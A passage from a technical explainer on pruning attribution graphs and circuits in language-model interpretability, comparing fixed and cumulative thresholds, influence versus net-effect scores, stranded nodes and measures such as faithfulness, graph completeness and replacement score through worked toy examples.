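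The score includes the target's influence, so an edge scores low if it feeds a feature that barely affects the output, even if the edge's weight is large. A cutoff on edge weight alone would keep that edge.

The scores of a node's outgoing edges add up to the node's influence, just as the edge scores of Marks and colleagues add up to a node's estimated effect. Each step of the walk uses one edge, so the total over all edges is again an average path length, this time in the pruned graph. Starting with the strongest, the algorithm keeps edges until they make up 98% of this total.

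That 2% contains many edges. Pruning typically reduces the number of edges 500-fold, but the node cut accounts for only about 100-fold of that. So if the edges are spread fairly evenly over the nodes, the edge cut must remove about four-fifths of the edges that remain after the node cut.

Normalizing a second time changes what the scores mean. In the small graph above, the logit lost the error node that supplied 45% of its input. Feature B now supplies all the remaining input, so its share rises from 0.55 to 1. The edge scores are calculated as if the error node had never existed, so 98% is a share of the smaller graph's total. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.98 therefore does not give the share of the original influence that remains.

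The effect is larger for features that lose many weak inputs. Suppose a feature t with an influence of 0.1 gets 40% of its input from feature g and 60% from dozens of weak features. If the node cut removes all the weak features, g's share rises from 40% to 100%. If t's influence stays the same, the score of the edge from g to t rises from 0.04 to 0.1. The edge is now more likely to survive, and g alone appears to activate t in the graph. Researchers need a separate measure, graph completeness, to see how much of the input was removed.

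Because of renormalization, loosening the node threshold can also remove an edge. Suppose t gets 0.5% of its input from a strong feature s and the rest from 199 weak ones. A strict node threshold removes the weak features, so the edge from s has a share of 1. A looser threshold keeps them, and the share of the edge from s drops to 0.005, which may put it among the weakest 2%. This cannot happen under the fixed thresholds of Marks and colleagues, because lowering T_N does not change the score of an edge between two nodes already in the circuit.

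### Where the cut stops and what it strands

In the pseudocode, the node pass keeps only nodes whose running share is at or below 0.8, so it drops the node that crosses this threshold. The edge pass keeps the edge that crosses its threshold of 0.98, along with any edges tied with it.

Other descriptions of the node cut include the node that brings the total to the threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes keeping the smallest number of top nodes that together reach 80%. In the small graph, this would keep the error node and remove nothing. In a graph with thousands of nodes, one extra node makes little difference.

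The node pruning step in the pseudocode needs an exception for logits, but has none. Logits have zero influence, so they rank last, and the step as printed would remove the outputs that the graph is meant to explain. The pseudocode also has no exception for tokens, so a token with little influence would disappear from the graph. That makes the graph smaller, but readers can no longer see that the token was in the prompt and had little effect.

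Pruning can also disconnect a high-influence node from the output. Suppose an early feature is the only input to 100 later features, each with an influence of 0.005. The early feature has an influence of 0.5 and easily survives, but all 100 later features may fall below the cut. If they do, the early feature has no path to the output, so its influence in the edge pass is zero.

A feature can lose its inputs in the same way. The backward walk then stops at that feature as if it were a token, so the computation appears to start there. Removing a stranded node can strand another, so a cleanup step has to repeat until nothing changes. The pseudocode does not include this step.

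### Long prompts

Computing the graph takes one backward pass for each target node, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder averages 235 active features per token, so a prompt of 100 tokens would need about 23,500 backward passes. Most of these would be for nodes that the next step removes.

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build the graph from the output backward. They first compute the inputs of the logits. Then they estimate the influence of every node found so far, choose the most influential among those whose inputs are still unknown, and compute their inputs. They repeat this until they have explored a set number of nodes. Until the algorithm computes a node's inputs, it treats the node like an error node, which has none.

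When the algorithm computes a node's inputs, it gets the full set, so their shares are correct from the start. Early estimates of a feature's influence can still be too low, but not too high, because they omit paths through unexplored nodes. The method could therefore overlook an early feature that acts through hundreds of weak later ones, since none of these would reach the front of the queue. It should work well when most of the influence runs through a few strong features.

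### The circuit-tracer library

Most researchers outside Anthropic run this algorithm through circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Hanna and colleagues published in 2025. It works on models of up to 14 billion parameters and, like the original method, needs only a prompt. The library computes the graph first and prunes it only when the user creates the files for viewing, so the user can prune the same graph again at another threshold without repeating the compute-intensive step.

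The library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they already make up 95% of the probability, and weights each token by its probability. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", and the model assigned probabilities of 0.441 to "Austin" and 0.077 to "not". A path to "Austin" therefore counts almost six times as much as an equally strong path to "not", but features that promote "not" can still enter the graph.

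Marks and colleagues would get a different set of features by explaining the difference between two tokens' logits, because a feature that raises both logits equally has no effect on the difference. Users of circuit-tracer can also start from a function of the logits, such as a difference. *DifFRACT*, which traces image generators, starts from a single feature inside the model and sets its influence to 1. In this setup, the total influence exactly equals the average path length.

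Hanna and colleagues write that the library prunes with the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues. They don't specify where the cut stops, which types of node it always keeps or how it removes stranded nodes, so those details are left to the code. The help text for version 0.5.0 of their package, released from a copy of the project, describes keeping nodes with cumulative influence at or above the threshold. Taken literally, that would keep the least influential nodes, so it probably means keeping enough nodes to reach the threshold.

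The same package defaults to 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, and it limits the graph to 7,500 features. When a prompt has more active features than that, the 80% applies to the influence within the smaller graph.

Researchers do not always use the defaults. The example code in the paper by Hanna and colleagues uses 0.95 for edges, as does *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). Hanna and colleagues also put two case studies on Neuronpedia, with links that set pruning thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. Published graphs made with the same library can therefore differ in how much they leave out.

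*CIRCUS* (2026) deals with this by pruning the same graph at many combinations of node and edge thresholds. It gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of settings in which the edge survives. An edge that survived in 20 of 25 settings would score 0.8. If fixed thresholds were applied to a single ranking, the stability score would only restate an edge's rank. But renormalization changes an edge's influence score from setting to setting, so a high stability score means that the edge's survival does not depend on which other nodes survived.

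The stability score depends on which settings the researcher tries, and *CIRCUS* offers no formal guarantee on the number of false edges. All the settings also use the same influence scores, so an edge whose influence is overestimated can remain in the circuit under every setting.

### Taking the share separately for each layer or node

A pruning rule can keep a set share of the total within each layer instead of ranking the whole graph at once. Tan and colleagues, who trace a wrong token back through the model's internal states, offer this rule as an alternative to their fixed cutoff. A layer with small weights then keeps its strongest edges, whereas a single cutoff for the whole graph might remove them all. After this cut, they discard every node and edge that is not connected to the output they are explaining.

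In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed share of the influence on each target node separately. They use the pruned graph to find which features to change when editing a fact in a language model, such as the name of the current US president. They compute a matrix B of all-path effects with the same formula as above. For each node v, they rank the earlier nodes u by B_{v,u}, normalize these scores, and keep the highest-ranked edges until the running total reaches a threshold τ. Finally, they remove nodes that no longer feed into any other node.

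The edge cut of Ameisen and colleagues ranks all the edges in the graph together, so it can remove every input of a minor feature. Liu and colleagues choose inputs separately for each feature and keep the main ones, however little the feature matters to the output. With their method, a minor feature disappears only if it is not among the main inputs of anything that remains.

Ranking by B also mixes direct and indirect effects. Suppose u has a direct effect of only 0.01 on v and an effect of 0.8 through a third feature. The total of 0.81 ranks u near the top, so the graph keeps the direct edge from u to v even though the direct effect is tiny. Ameisen and colleagues instead use all paths to measure how much the target matters, but only the direct share to measure how much the edge contributes to it.

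The stopping rule matters more here than in a single ranking. Liu and colleagues' printed algorithm also removes the edge that brings the total to τ. If one source accounts for 85% of a feature's score and τ is 0.8, the feature loses all its inputs, even that one. In the main text, they say only that the remaining edges are removed once the total reaches τ, which could mean that the edge that brings it there is kept.

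Other details are also unclear. The printed algorithm has one threshold, but the settings include separate thresholds for nodes (0.8, or 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B) and edges (0.98, or 0.99 for Llama 3.1 8B). The formulas do not take absolute values or divide by each node's total input. Without absolute values, positive and negative paths can cancel, and sources that mainly suppress a feature rank last among its sources. The paper's example graph contains suppressing edges, so pruning does not remove all of them.

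After 1,000 edits to Gemma-2-2B on a dataset of counterfactual statements, the model gave the new answer for every edited prompt and for 89% of rephrased ones, and it kept its old answer on 92% of unrelated prompts. These results are weak evidence for the pruning rule, because Liu and colleagues edit only the features in the pruned graph that are active on the last token of the subject, such as the end of a person's name.

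Liu and colleagues had a good reason to narrow the selection. Two prompts about different people's native languages, both with the answer "Dutch", shared features that represented languages in general, so changing those features to edit one person's language could affect the other's too. They also tested whether the overlap between two sets of features could identify a rephrased version of the same fact. This worked in 41% of cases with all the features in the pruned graphs of Gemma-2-2B, and in 94% with only the features on the subject's last token. Influence measures how much a feature contributes to an answer, so a feature that contributes to many answers can rank as high as one that is specific to the fact.

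## Both rules applied to one small graph

Two published graphs of the same sentence could differ for reasons unrelated to the threshold, because Marks and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues also make different choices before the cut:

| Choice | Marks and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | SAE features | Cross-layer transcoder features |
| Contrast | Usually a second sentence to compare with | None |
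| Score | Net effect on a metric, so opposing paths cancel | Unsigned share of the paths to the logits, so opposing paths add up |
| Data | Average over many examples | One prompt |

Researchers can change most of these separately. The library by Hanna and colleagues can trace the difference between two logits, which adds a contrast between outputs without a second sentence. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) scores cross-layer transcoder features by attribution patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt, then keeps the K highest-scoring features on each prompt, with K between 50 and 800. An invented example can vary the score and the cut while holding everything else fixed.

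### The graph and its scores

The graph has two tokens (E1 and E2), four features (A, B, C and S) and one logit (Y). Its edges are:

| From | To | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A | +6 |
| E1 | S | +1 |
| E2 | S | +3 |
| S | B | +2 |
| S | C | +2 |
| A | Y | +6 |
| B | Y | +2 |
| C | Y | −2 |

Each feature's activation is the sum of its inputs, so A is 6, S is 4, and B and C are both 2. Y is 6 + 2 − 2 = 6. The effects of removal are linear, so if S loses half its activation, B and C lose half of theirs. Real features are less linear, but this simplification lets us calculate every score exactly.

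The net effect of a node is how much Y falls when we set the node to zero. Setting A to zero lowers Y by 6. Setting S to zero turns off both B and C, so Y loses 2 and gains 2, and the net effect is 0. E2 acts only through S, so its net effect is also 0. E1 has a net effect of 6, all through A, because its small contribution through S cancels.

Influence is calculated from the absolute values of the inputs, which add up to 10 for Y. A therefore has a share of 0.6, and B and C have 0.2 each. S supplies all the input to both B and C, so its influence is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. E1 supplies all of A's input and a quarter of S's, so its influence is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. E2 supplies the other three-quarters of S's input, so its influence is 0.3.

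| Node | Net effect | Influence | Running share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 6 | 0.7 | 29% |
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 54% |
| S | 0 | 0.4 | 71% |
| E2 | 0 | 0.3 | 83% |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 92% |
| C | −2 | 0.2 | 100% |

### What each rule keeps

A fixed threshold of 1 on the net effects keeps E1, A, B and C. It drops S, the only feature that drives B and C, so they now have no inputs. No positive threshold would keep S, because its net effect is exactly zero. A reader would see B and C pushing Y in opposite directions by the same amount, with no sign that they have a common cause.

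Checking the output would not reveal the problem. If a researcher sets S and E2 to zero and reruns the graph, B and C also turn off, leaving half of the circuit's features and tokens inactive, but Y is still 6.

A cumulative cut at 0.8 on influence keeps E1, A and S, which together have 71% of the total influence. It stops there because adding E2 would raise the share to 83%. This time the cut keeps S but removes B and C, the features through which S acts. Only 60% of the path weight from tokens to Y remains, all of it on the path from E1 through A.

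With B and C gone, A supplies all of Y's remaining input, so the edges from E1 to A and from A to Y both score 1. The edge from E1 to S scores 0 because S no longer leads to Y. A 98% edge cut then removes that edge, which leaves S with no edges.

The node cut in *DifFRACT*, the image-generator study, keeps the node that takes the total past 80%. Here that would add E2, but the surviving path weight would still be 60% because E2 can only reach Y through B and C.

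Loosening the cumulative threshold to 0.95 makes room for only one of B and C. They have the same influence, so which one stays depends on how the software sorts ties. If B stays, the graph shows S supporting Y with nothing opposing it, and Y's visible inputs add up to 8 although its value is 6. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that a circuit without the negative components can appear to recover all of the model's performance, or more, when it has only half of the positive ones.

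### Repairing stranded nodes

Tan et al. and Liu et al. both use the usual cleanup, which removes nodes with no path to the output. It would delete S from the cumulative graph, leaving the chain from E1 through A to Y.

It would not change the fixed-threshold graph, because B and C still lead to Y. That graph needs a cleanup in the other direction, removing features without inputs, which would delete B and C and leave the same chain, E1 to A to Y. Once cleaned up, the two graphs are identical, and neither shows that E2, S, B or C affected Y.

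The chain is a good summary of where the value of 6 came from, but it shows nothing about how the model processed E2. A reader interested in E2 would probably assume that the model ignored it.

The alternative is to repair the graph by adding nodes. In the fixed-threshold graph, restoring the inputs of B and C brings back S, and restoring the inputs of S brings back E2, which completes the graph. Repairing the cumulative graph means adding B and C to connect S to Y, and E2 to account for most of S's activation. Adding these nodes defeats the purpose of pruning in a graph this small. The repair might add only a few nodes to a graph with thousands, but a feature with hundreds of weak inputs would need a further cut to decide which to restore.

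Stranding can happen whenever a method scores the parts of a graph separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) criticizes methods that rank edges by gradient scores and keep the top k, because they can leave a disconnected set of edges that does not work as a circuit. The paper instead uses ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks how far the output moves from the full model's.

ACDC would do better on this graph, but not perfectly. Suppose it works backward from Y and accepts any removal that changes Y by less than 1. It keeps both edges out of S, because cutting either one alone changes Y by 2. It then removes both edges into S, because changing S has no effect on Y. The resulting circuit includes S, the common cause of B and C, but none of S's inputs, so it is disconnected at S instead of at B and C.

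### Swapping the scores and the cuts

Either cut can be applied to either score. A cumulative cut on net effects uses their absolute values, which add up to 16. E1 and A make up 75% of this total, and adding B would raise that to 87.5%, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps only E1 and A. A fixed cut that keeps every node with influence above 0.25 would keep E1, A, S and E2.

| Score | Fixed cut | Cumulative cut at 0.8 |
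|---|---|---|
| Net effect | E1, A, B, C (cut at 1) | E1, A |
| Influence | E1, A, S, E2 (cut at 0.25) | E1, A, S |

The choice of score determines how the graph treats cancellation. S appears in both graphs that use influence and in neither of those that use net effects. Changing the cut cannot alter this, because S ties for last place with a score of zero under net effects but ranks above B and C under influence.

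The cut only sets how far down the ranking to go. A fixed cut of 0.35 on influence would keep E1, A and S, the same nodes as the cumulative cut. For any single graph and score, a researcher can find a fixed threshold that matches a cumulative one, as long as no scores are tied at the boundary. The two kinds of cut can select different nodes only when the researcher reuses the same thresholds on another graph, where the scores may be larger, smaller or more spread out.

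### When cancellation matters

Whether S belongs in the graph depends on what the reader wants to use the graph for. S is no use to someone looking for a feature to switch off to change the model's answer, because switching off S doesn't change Y. The influence ranking would mislead this reader by putting S third, ahead of B and C, even though switching off either B or C would change Y by 2.

Leaving out S is the mistake for someone trying to understand the computation. Its net effect is zero only because B and C happen to cancel out on this prompt. If another prompt turned C off, S would raise Y by 2. A reader could predict this from the opposed pathways but not from the net effect alone.

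Opposed pathways occur in real graphs. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball". Features for the word "sport" promote the names of several sports, including football. Features for Michael Jordan activate basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". Explaining why the model did not answer "football" requires both pathways, even if their effects on that logit nearly cancel.

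Influence keeps opposed pathways only because it uses absolute values. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative weights to zero before normalizing. In the small graph, this gives C an influence of 0, so no cumulative threshold below 1 would keep it. B and S each get 0.25, and S now looks like a feature that simply supports Y. For a reader interested in S, this is worse than either main score, because net effect correctly gives S a total of zero and unsigned influence at least gives B and C equal weight.

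Unsigned influence also does not show that the pathways oppose each other, because S would have the same 0.4 if B and C both raised Y. The original edge weights still have their signs, so a graph that displays them can show the opposition as long as B and C are not pruned.

So far, the zero for S has been the correct net effect, but a gradient-based estimate can also give zero when the true effect is not zero. Suppose C responds less than its slope suggests, so that removing S removes only half of C's −2. Y then loses 2 through B and gains 1 through C, so the net effect of S is 1. Attribution patching still adds the two slopes and gets 0.

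*AtP* (2024) found this kind of error in practice. Attribution patching missed some important nodes because the gradients from their direct and indirect effects canceled. In two of the worst cases, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes that had a direct effect. The proposed remedy, GradDrop, sets the gradient to zero at a later layer, which blocks some indirect paths and breaks up the cancellation. If C were in a later layer than B, blocking C's layer would give S a score of 2 and E2 a score of 1.5, and both would pass a fixed cut at 1.

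GradDrop correctly changes the score instead of the cut, since no threshold can recover a node with a score of zero. But it also recovers nodes like the original S, whose net effect really is zero, so its score is a less faithful measure of net effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) still lists cancellation among the known failures of attribution patching, and notes that there is no general account of when the method is numerically reliable.

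Influence scores can't capture opposition in which one feature keeps another at zero, because the suppressed feature does not appear in the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues met this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people and facts switch off features for "can't answer". They found the missing features by comparing prompts about known and unknown names. The contrasting input pairs that Marks and colleagues use also help, because a feature that is off in one sentence and on in the other can still have a nonzero score.

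### When the effects get larger or smaller

Now suppose all of Y's inputs double, so A contributes 12, B 4 and C −4. The net effects of E1, A, B and C double too. With a fixed cut at 3, the circuit grows from two nodes (E1 and A) to four. Cumulative pruning gives the same result as before, because each input's share of the total has not changed.

If the doubling comes only from a change of units, the model is doing the same thing, but a researcher comparing the two circuits might wrongly conclude that B and C had joined the computation. The same mistake could happen when comparing two models whose logits typically differ in size. A cumulative cut avoids this problem.

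If the doubling is real, the fixed threshold gives the reader useful information. B now changes Y by 4 instead of 2, which multiplies the odds of that token against any other by about 55 instead of 7. A researcher who has decided that only effects above 3 matter would now want B in the circuit.

The two rules differ most when the total effect is small. Suppose Y's inputs shrink to a hundredth of their original size, so that A contributes 0.06 and B and C contribute 0.02 and −0.02. A fixed cut at 1 leaves an empty graph. The cumulative cut still keeps E1, A and S, so the graph looks just like the original. A reader could spend hours labeling the features behind an effect too small to matter. Reporting the total effect next to the graph would prevent this, as would requiring a minimum total, which Tan and colleagues do before they trace a pair of tokens.

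In a graph with several logits, the result of cumulative-influence pruning can depend on scale. Doubling every logit makes the model more confident, so the most likely token gets more of the weight and the features behind the other tokens lose influence. This dependence is indirect, though, and gives little information about the size of any one effect.

The scale of the scores can also vary within a graph. Tan and colleagues recommend their fixed threshold when scores are of similar size across layers. Keeping a set share for each pair of layers suits graphs where the sizes differ, but the pruned graph no longer shows that some layers contribute much less than others.

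### When the scores are concentrated or spread out

The cuts also respond differently to how evenly the scores are distributed. Here are two sets of scores that both add up to 100:

| Scores | Nodes kept by a fixed cut at 5 | Nodes kept by a cumulative cut at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 10 and twenty 1s | 3 | 3 |
| One hundred 1s | 0 | 80 |

Both rules keep the same nodes when a few nodes dominate. If the scores are diffuse, the fixed threshold removes every node, which could lead a reader to think there is nothing to explain, although the nodes' total effect is the same as in the first case. The empty graph does correctly show that no single node matters much, and the reader doesn't have to label features that have little effect on their own.

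The cumulative cut keeps eighty nodes, which shows that the behavior depends on many small contributions. But the twenty nodes it removes score just as high as the eighty it keeps, so the scores don't justify treating the eighty as the circuit and everything else as irrelevant.

Chen and colleagues use a fixed count, which keeps the graph readable in both cases but hides the difference between them. With K = 3, this rule would keep the three dominant nodes from the concentrated set and three arbitrary ones from the diffuse set, so the two graphs would look equally simple.

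Judging each node alone is also riskiest when scores are weak, because nodes that do little separately may do more together. Chen and colleagues therefore rescore features near the cutoff by testing them in pairs with features that have already made the cut. A feature moves up if restoring the pair has a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. On a task where the model has to choose the correct name from two, 50 features chosen this way matched the model's output about as well as 75 chosen by the baseline methods. With 200 features, the rescoring made no difference.

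*DifFRACT* provides a real example of concentrated and diffuse influence. It traces features in an image generator's separate text and image streams. After the researchers merged token positions, the median graph had 900 nodes for image features and 1,010 for text features. Pruning with the same 80% threshold reduced these medians to 310 and 493. The researchers attribute the difference to influence being concentrated in a few features in the image stream and spread more evenly in the text stream.

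They also apply the 80% cutoff to each stream separately. In a single ranking, the strongest image features could account for most of the 80% and exclude whole layers of text features that take part in the computation. Separate rankings keep features from both streams, but also keep some text features that have less influence than some of the removed image features.

Error nodes can distort the result in a similar way, because one error node may have a very large score. Suppose an error node with a score of 400 joins the hundred features that score 1. It makes up 80% of the new total of 500, so a cumulative cut at 80% would keep the error node and none of the features. *DifFRACT* avoids this by leaving error nodes out of the ranking and always keeping them in the graph. With that rule, the graph would have the error node and eighty features, and the reader could see what the features explain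 and how much they leave unexplained.

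## Graph size and how much of the output it explains

A pruned graph has to be small enough to read and still account for most of what the model does. Size is easy to count, but there are four ways to measure how much a graph explains. Two come from Marks and colleagues, who ablate parts of the model and measure how much of the metric remains. The other two come from Ameisen and colleagues, who calculate them from the graph's edge weights without running the model again.

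### Running the model with parts ablated

Faithfulness is the share of the behavior that a circuit can produce on its own. To measure it, Marks and colleagues hold every node outside the circuit C at its average value, run the model on many sentences, and take the average metric, m(C). They compare this with the full model M, where nothing is ablated, and with the empty circuit ∅, where everything is:

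$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the metric is 2.2 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 1.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is (1.2 − 0.2) / (2.2 − 0.2) = 0.5. The averages are computed separately for each token position.

Complement faithfulness applies the same formula to the model with the circuit ablated and everything else running. It should be close to 0. If much of the metric remains, the model can also produce the behavior through components outside the circuit.

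Both tests ablate nodes, not edges. All the connections between the remaining nodes still work, including those that the edge threshold T_E removed from the graph. A circuit can therefore have perfect faithfulness even if its graph has the wrong edges.

### Scoring the graph itself

The two graph scores are easiest to understand through the backward random walk, which starts at the logits and ends at a token or an error node. The replacement score R is the probability that the walk ends at a token, which equals the total influence of the token nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors, so the walk also stops at those nodes.

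Graph completeness is about single steps instead of whole paths. For each feature and logit in the graph, it takes the share of the input that comes from retained features and tokens. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. In terms of the walk, this is the share of steps that do not land on an error or a removed node. A walk ends as soon as it lands on one, so this happens at most once per walk, and the two scores are related by

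$$\text{graph completeness} = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{\bar{L}}$$

where L̄ is the average number of steps in a walk. Every walk has at least one step, so graph completeness is never lower than the replacement score. Take the earlier graph in which a logit gets 55% of its input from a chain of two features and 45% from an error node. Its replacement score is 0.55, but its graph completeness is 0.79, because the inputs of the two features are fully explained. Ameisen and colleagues describe graph completeness as giving partial credit, while the replacement score rewards complete explanations.

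"Completeness" has two meanings. Marks and colleagues use it for complement faithfulness, which should be near 0, whereas graph completeness should be near 1. A reported completeness of 0.1 could therefore mean that a circuit is excellent, by the first measure, or that it explains almost nothing, by the second.

### Four scores for the same circuit

The small graph with opposed pathways shows how far the measures can disagree. Its output Y was 6, made up of 6 from feature A, 2 from B and −2 from C. The table scores two of the graph's circuits, the chain from E1 through A to Y and the whole graph except C, using zero ablation.

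| Measure | Ideal value | E1 and A only | Everything except C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Complement faithfulness | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Graph completeness | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Replacement score | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The chain gets perfect scores on both ablation tests because the effects of B and C cancel. But B and C supply 40% of Y's unsigned input, so leaving them out lowers the replacement score by that much. Adding back everything except C improves both graph scores but raises Y to 8, which moves faithfulness away from its ideal value. Faithfulness and graph completeness are therefore on different scales, and a score of 0.7 on one can't be converted into a score on the other.

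A fixed-threshold circuit includes error nodes with large effects, and these can raise its faithfulness, but error nodes in an attribution graph always lower both scores, even if pruning keeps them.

### Circuits under a fixed threshold

Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness at many values of T_N for all four types of subject-verb agreement. They found the circuits with one set of sentence pairs and tested them on another. Nodes in early layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences often used different words, so the researchers tested only the last two-thirds of each circuit (from layer 2 onward in Pythia). The results therefore do not show whether the early part of a circuit is correct.

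| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE nodes that explain most of the behavior | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| SAE nodes to ablate to eliminate it | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate to eliminate it | hundreds | thousands |

The Pythia figures changed little between versions of the paper, from "less than 100 nodes" in the earlier version to 100 in the final one. But the reported contrast with neurons is probably too large, because Arora and colleagues later found that neurons measured inside the MLP, instead of at its output, give far smaller circuits.

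It takes many more nodes to reproduce the behavior than to destroy it. This makes sense if the model needs several steps to get from the subject to the verb, since breaking any one of them loses the answer. Low complement faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is a full explanation, because a circuit with only a few essential nodes would score well on it and could still have a faithfulness near zero.

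Error nodes account for part of the advantage over neurons. An error node is a whole vector, which can carry much more information than one neuron, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that counting each as a single node is unfair. They repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Also removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful even a very large circuit could be. The errors make up only 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, but everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through the residual stream, so small losses there can build up.

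Marks and colleagues also noticed that with better SAEs, a smaller share of the total effect went through error nodes. They suggest using this share as a measure of SAE quality. It would also be useful to report it alongside a circuit's faithfulness, since a score of 0.8 can come from features that people can label or from error nodes, which nobody can label.

### The circuit with 86 nodes

The relative-clause circuit that Marks and colleagues labeled by hand in Pythia has 86 nodes at a threshold of T_N = 0.1, and its faithfulness is only 0.21. It seems odd that these 86 nodes explain about a fifth of the behavior when the 100 nodes in the earlier result explain most of it.

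Most of the gap probably arises because the 100-node figure averages over the four types of agreement, while the 86-node circuit covers only agreement across a relative clause. In those sentences the model has to carry the subject's number past another noun and verb, so it may well need more nodes than in a sentence like "The parents are". The researchers also tuned the circuit's threshold to keep it small enough to label, not to make it highly faithful.

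The node counts may also cover different layers. If the 100 nodes come only from the layers that the test covers, they make up a larger circuit than the 86, many of which are in early layers. The group that detects whether the subject is singular or plural has 56 of the 86 nodes and begins at the embeddings.

Gemma shows the same pattern. The circuit the researchers labeled has 223 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, while it takes about 500 nodes on average to explain most of the behavior.

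The two pathways described earlier for these sentences therefore come from circuits that reproduce about a fifth of the behavior. About a fifth of the nodes in the Pythia circuit are error nodes. The pathways may be real, but the other four-fifths of the behavior could depend on features that nobody has examined.

### Graphs under a cumulative threshold

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four node thresholds. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which their 18-layer model completes with "SG".

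| Node threshold | Nodes | Graph completeness | Gain per 10 extra nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.004 |

The first 27 nodes account for most of the score. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 99 nodes but raises the score by only 0.04, so few readers would want the larger graph. Whether to go from 0.8 to 0.9 is a harder choice, because it raises the score by 0.13 but leaves two and a half times as many nodes to label.

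At every setting, graph completeness is lower than the threshold, partly because error nodes count toward the threshold. Reading "pruned at 0.8" as "80% explained" would overestimate this graph's completeness by 10 points.

This graph was small. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and that the usual tenfold cut in nodes reduces graph completeness by about 20%.

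Pruning should lower the replacement score more than it lowers graph completeness. According to the formula above, if walks average three steps and pruning does not change their length, a loss of 0.01 in graph completeness means a loss of 0.03 in replacement score. In practice pruning shortens the walks, so the ratio is somewhat lower.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reports both scores for five short prompts to Gemma-2-2B. Birardi selected features using cumulative thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, then grouped them by how they respond to related prompts. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the selection left 39 features.

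| | Full graph | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Graph completeness (average) | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score (average) | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Error nodes reduce the replacement score of the full, unpruned graphs by 0.30, and selecting features reduces it by another 0.16. On these prompts, the transcoder's errors therefore leave more of the path from input to output unexplained than pruning does, and no pruning threshold can recover the part lost to those errors.

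The graph completeness and replacement scores fall because the graph keeps only 39 features and loses some of the routes to the output that run through the others. Birardi argues that the lower replacement score reflects a higher level of abstraction rather than a loss of explanatory power. But the abstraction comes from how the features are grouped, which has almost no effect on the scores. When he grouped the same 39 features in three different ways, graph completeness stayed at about 0.81 and replacement at about 0.49.

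Published diagrams usually cover less than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues draw simplified versions with a few groups of features and deliberately do not score them. These diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that identify an addition problem as math. The pruned graph's score, even when high, does not measure how much of the graph the diagram includes.

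### What longer paths do to the scores

The type of transcoder affects coverage even at the same threshold. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with a set of per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features in total. The path lengths below are for an analogy about capital cities, and the scores are for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

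| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path from token to logit | 2.3 steps | 3.7 steps |
| Graph completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The graph completeness scores are almost equal, so in both graphs about one step in five lands on an error. The per-layer graph has a much lower replacement score because its walks take more steps and so have more chances to hit an error. The formula above gives average walks of about 2.0 steps for the cross-layer graph and 2.9 for the per-layer graph. These are shorter than the paths in the table partly because they include walks that end early at an error.

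Per-layer paths are long partly because these graphs repeat a feature each time the model amplifies the same information. Many models may need this amplification because the values in their residual stream grow from layer to layer, and information from earlier layers would otherwise become too small by comparison.

This repetition also distorts a cut by share of total influence. Suppose a logit gets 60% of its input through one repeated concept and 8% from each of five other features, leaving out tokens to keep the sums short. In a cross-layer graph, the concept is one feature with an influence of 0.6, and the total influence is 1. A cut at 80% keeps that feature and two of the other five, for a combined 76%.

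In a per-layer graph, the same concept might be a chain of seven features, each with an influence of 0.6, so the total rises to 7 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.08 = 4.6. The same cut now keeps six of the seven features, which account for 78% of the total, and none of the five with an influence of 0.08. The graph has twice as many nodes as the cross-layer one but shows fewer of the things that affect the logit. If the dropped feature is in the middle of the chain, nothing connects the earlier features to the output.

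Ameisen and colleagues mention a similar risk, which they call chain-breaking. If the transcoder never learned one of the features in a chain, researchers cannot trace the path back past that point. This is also more likely in long chains.

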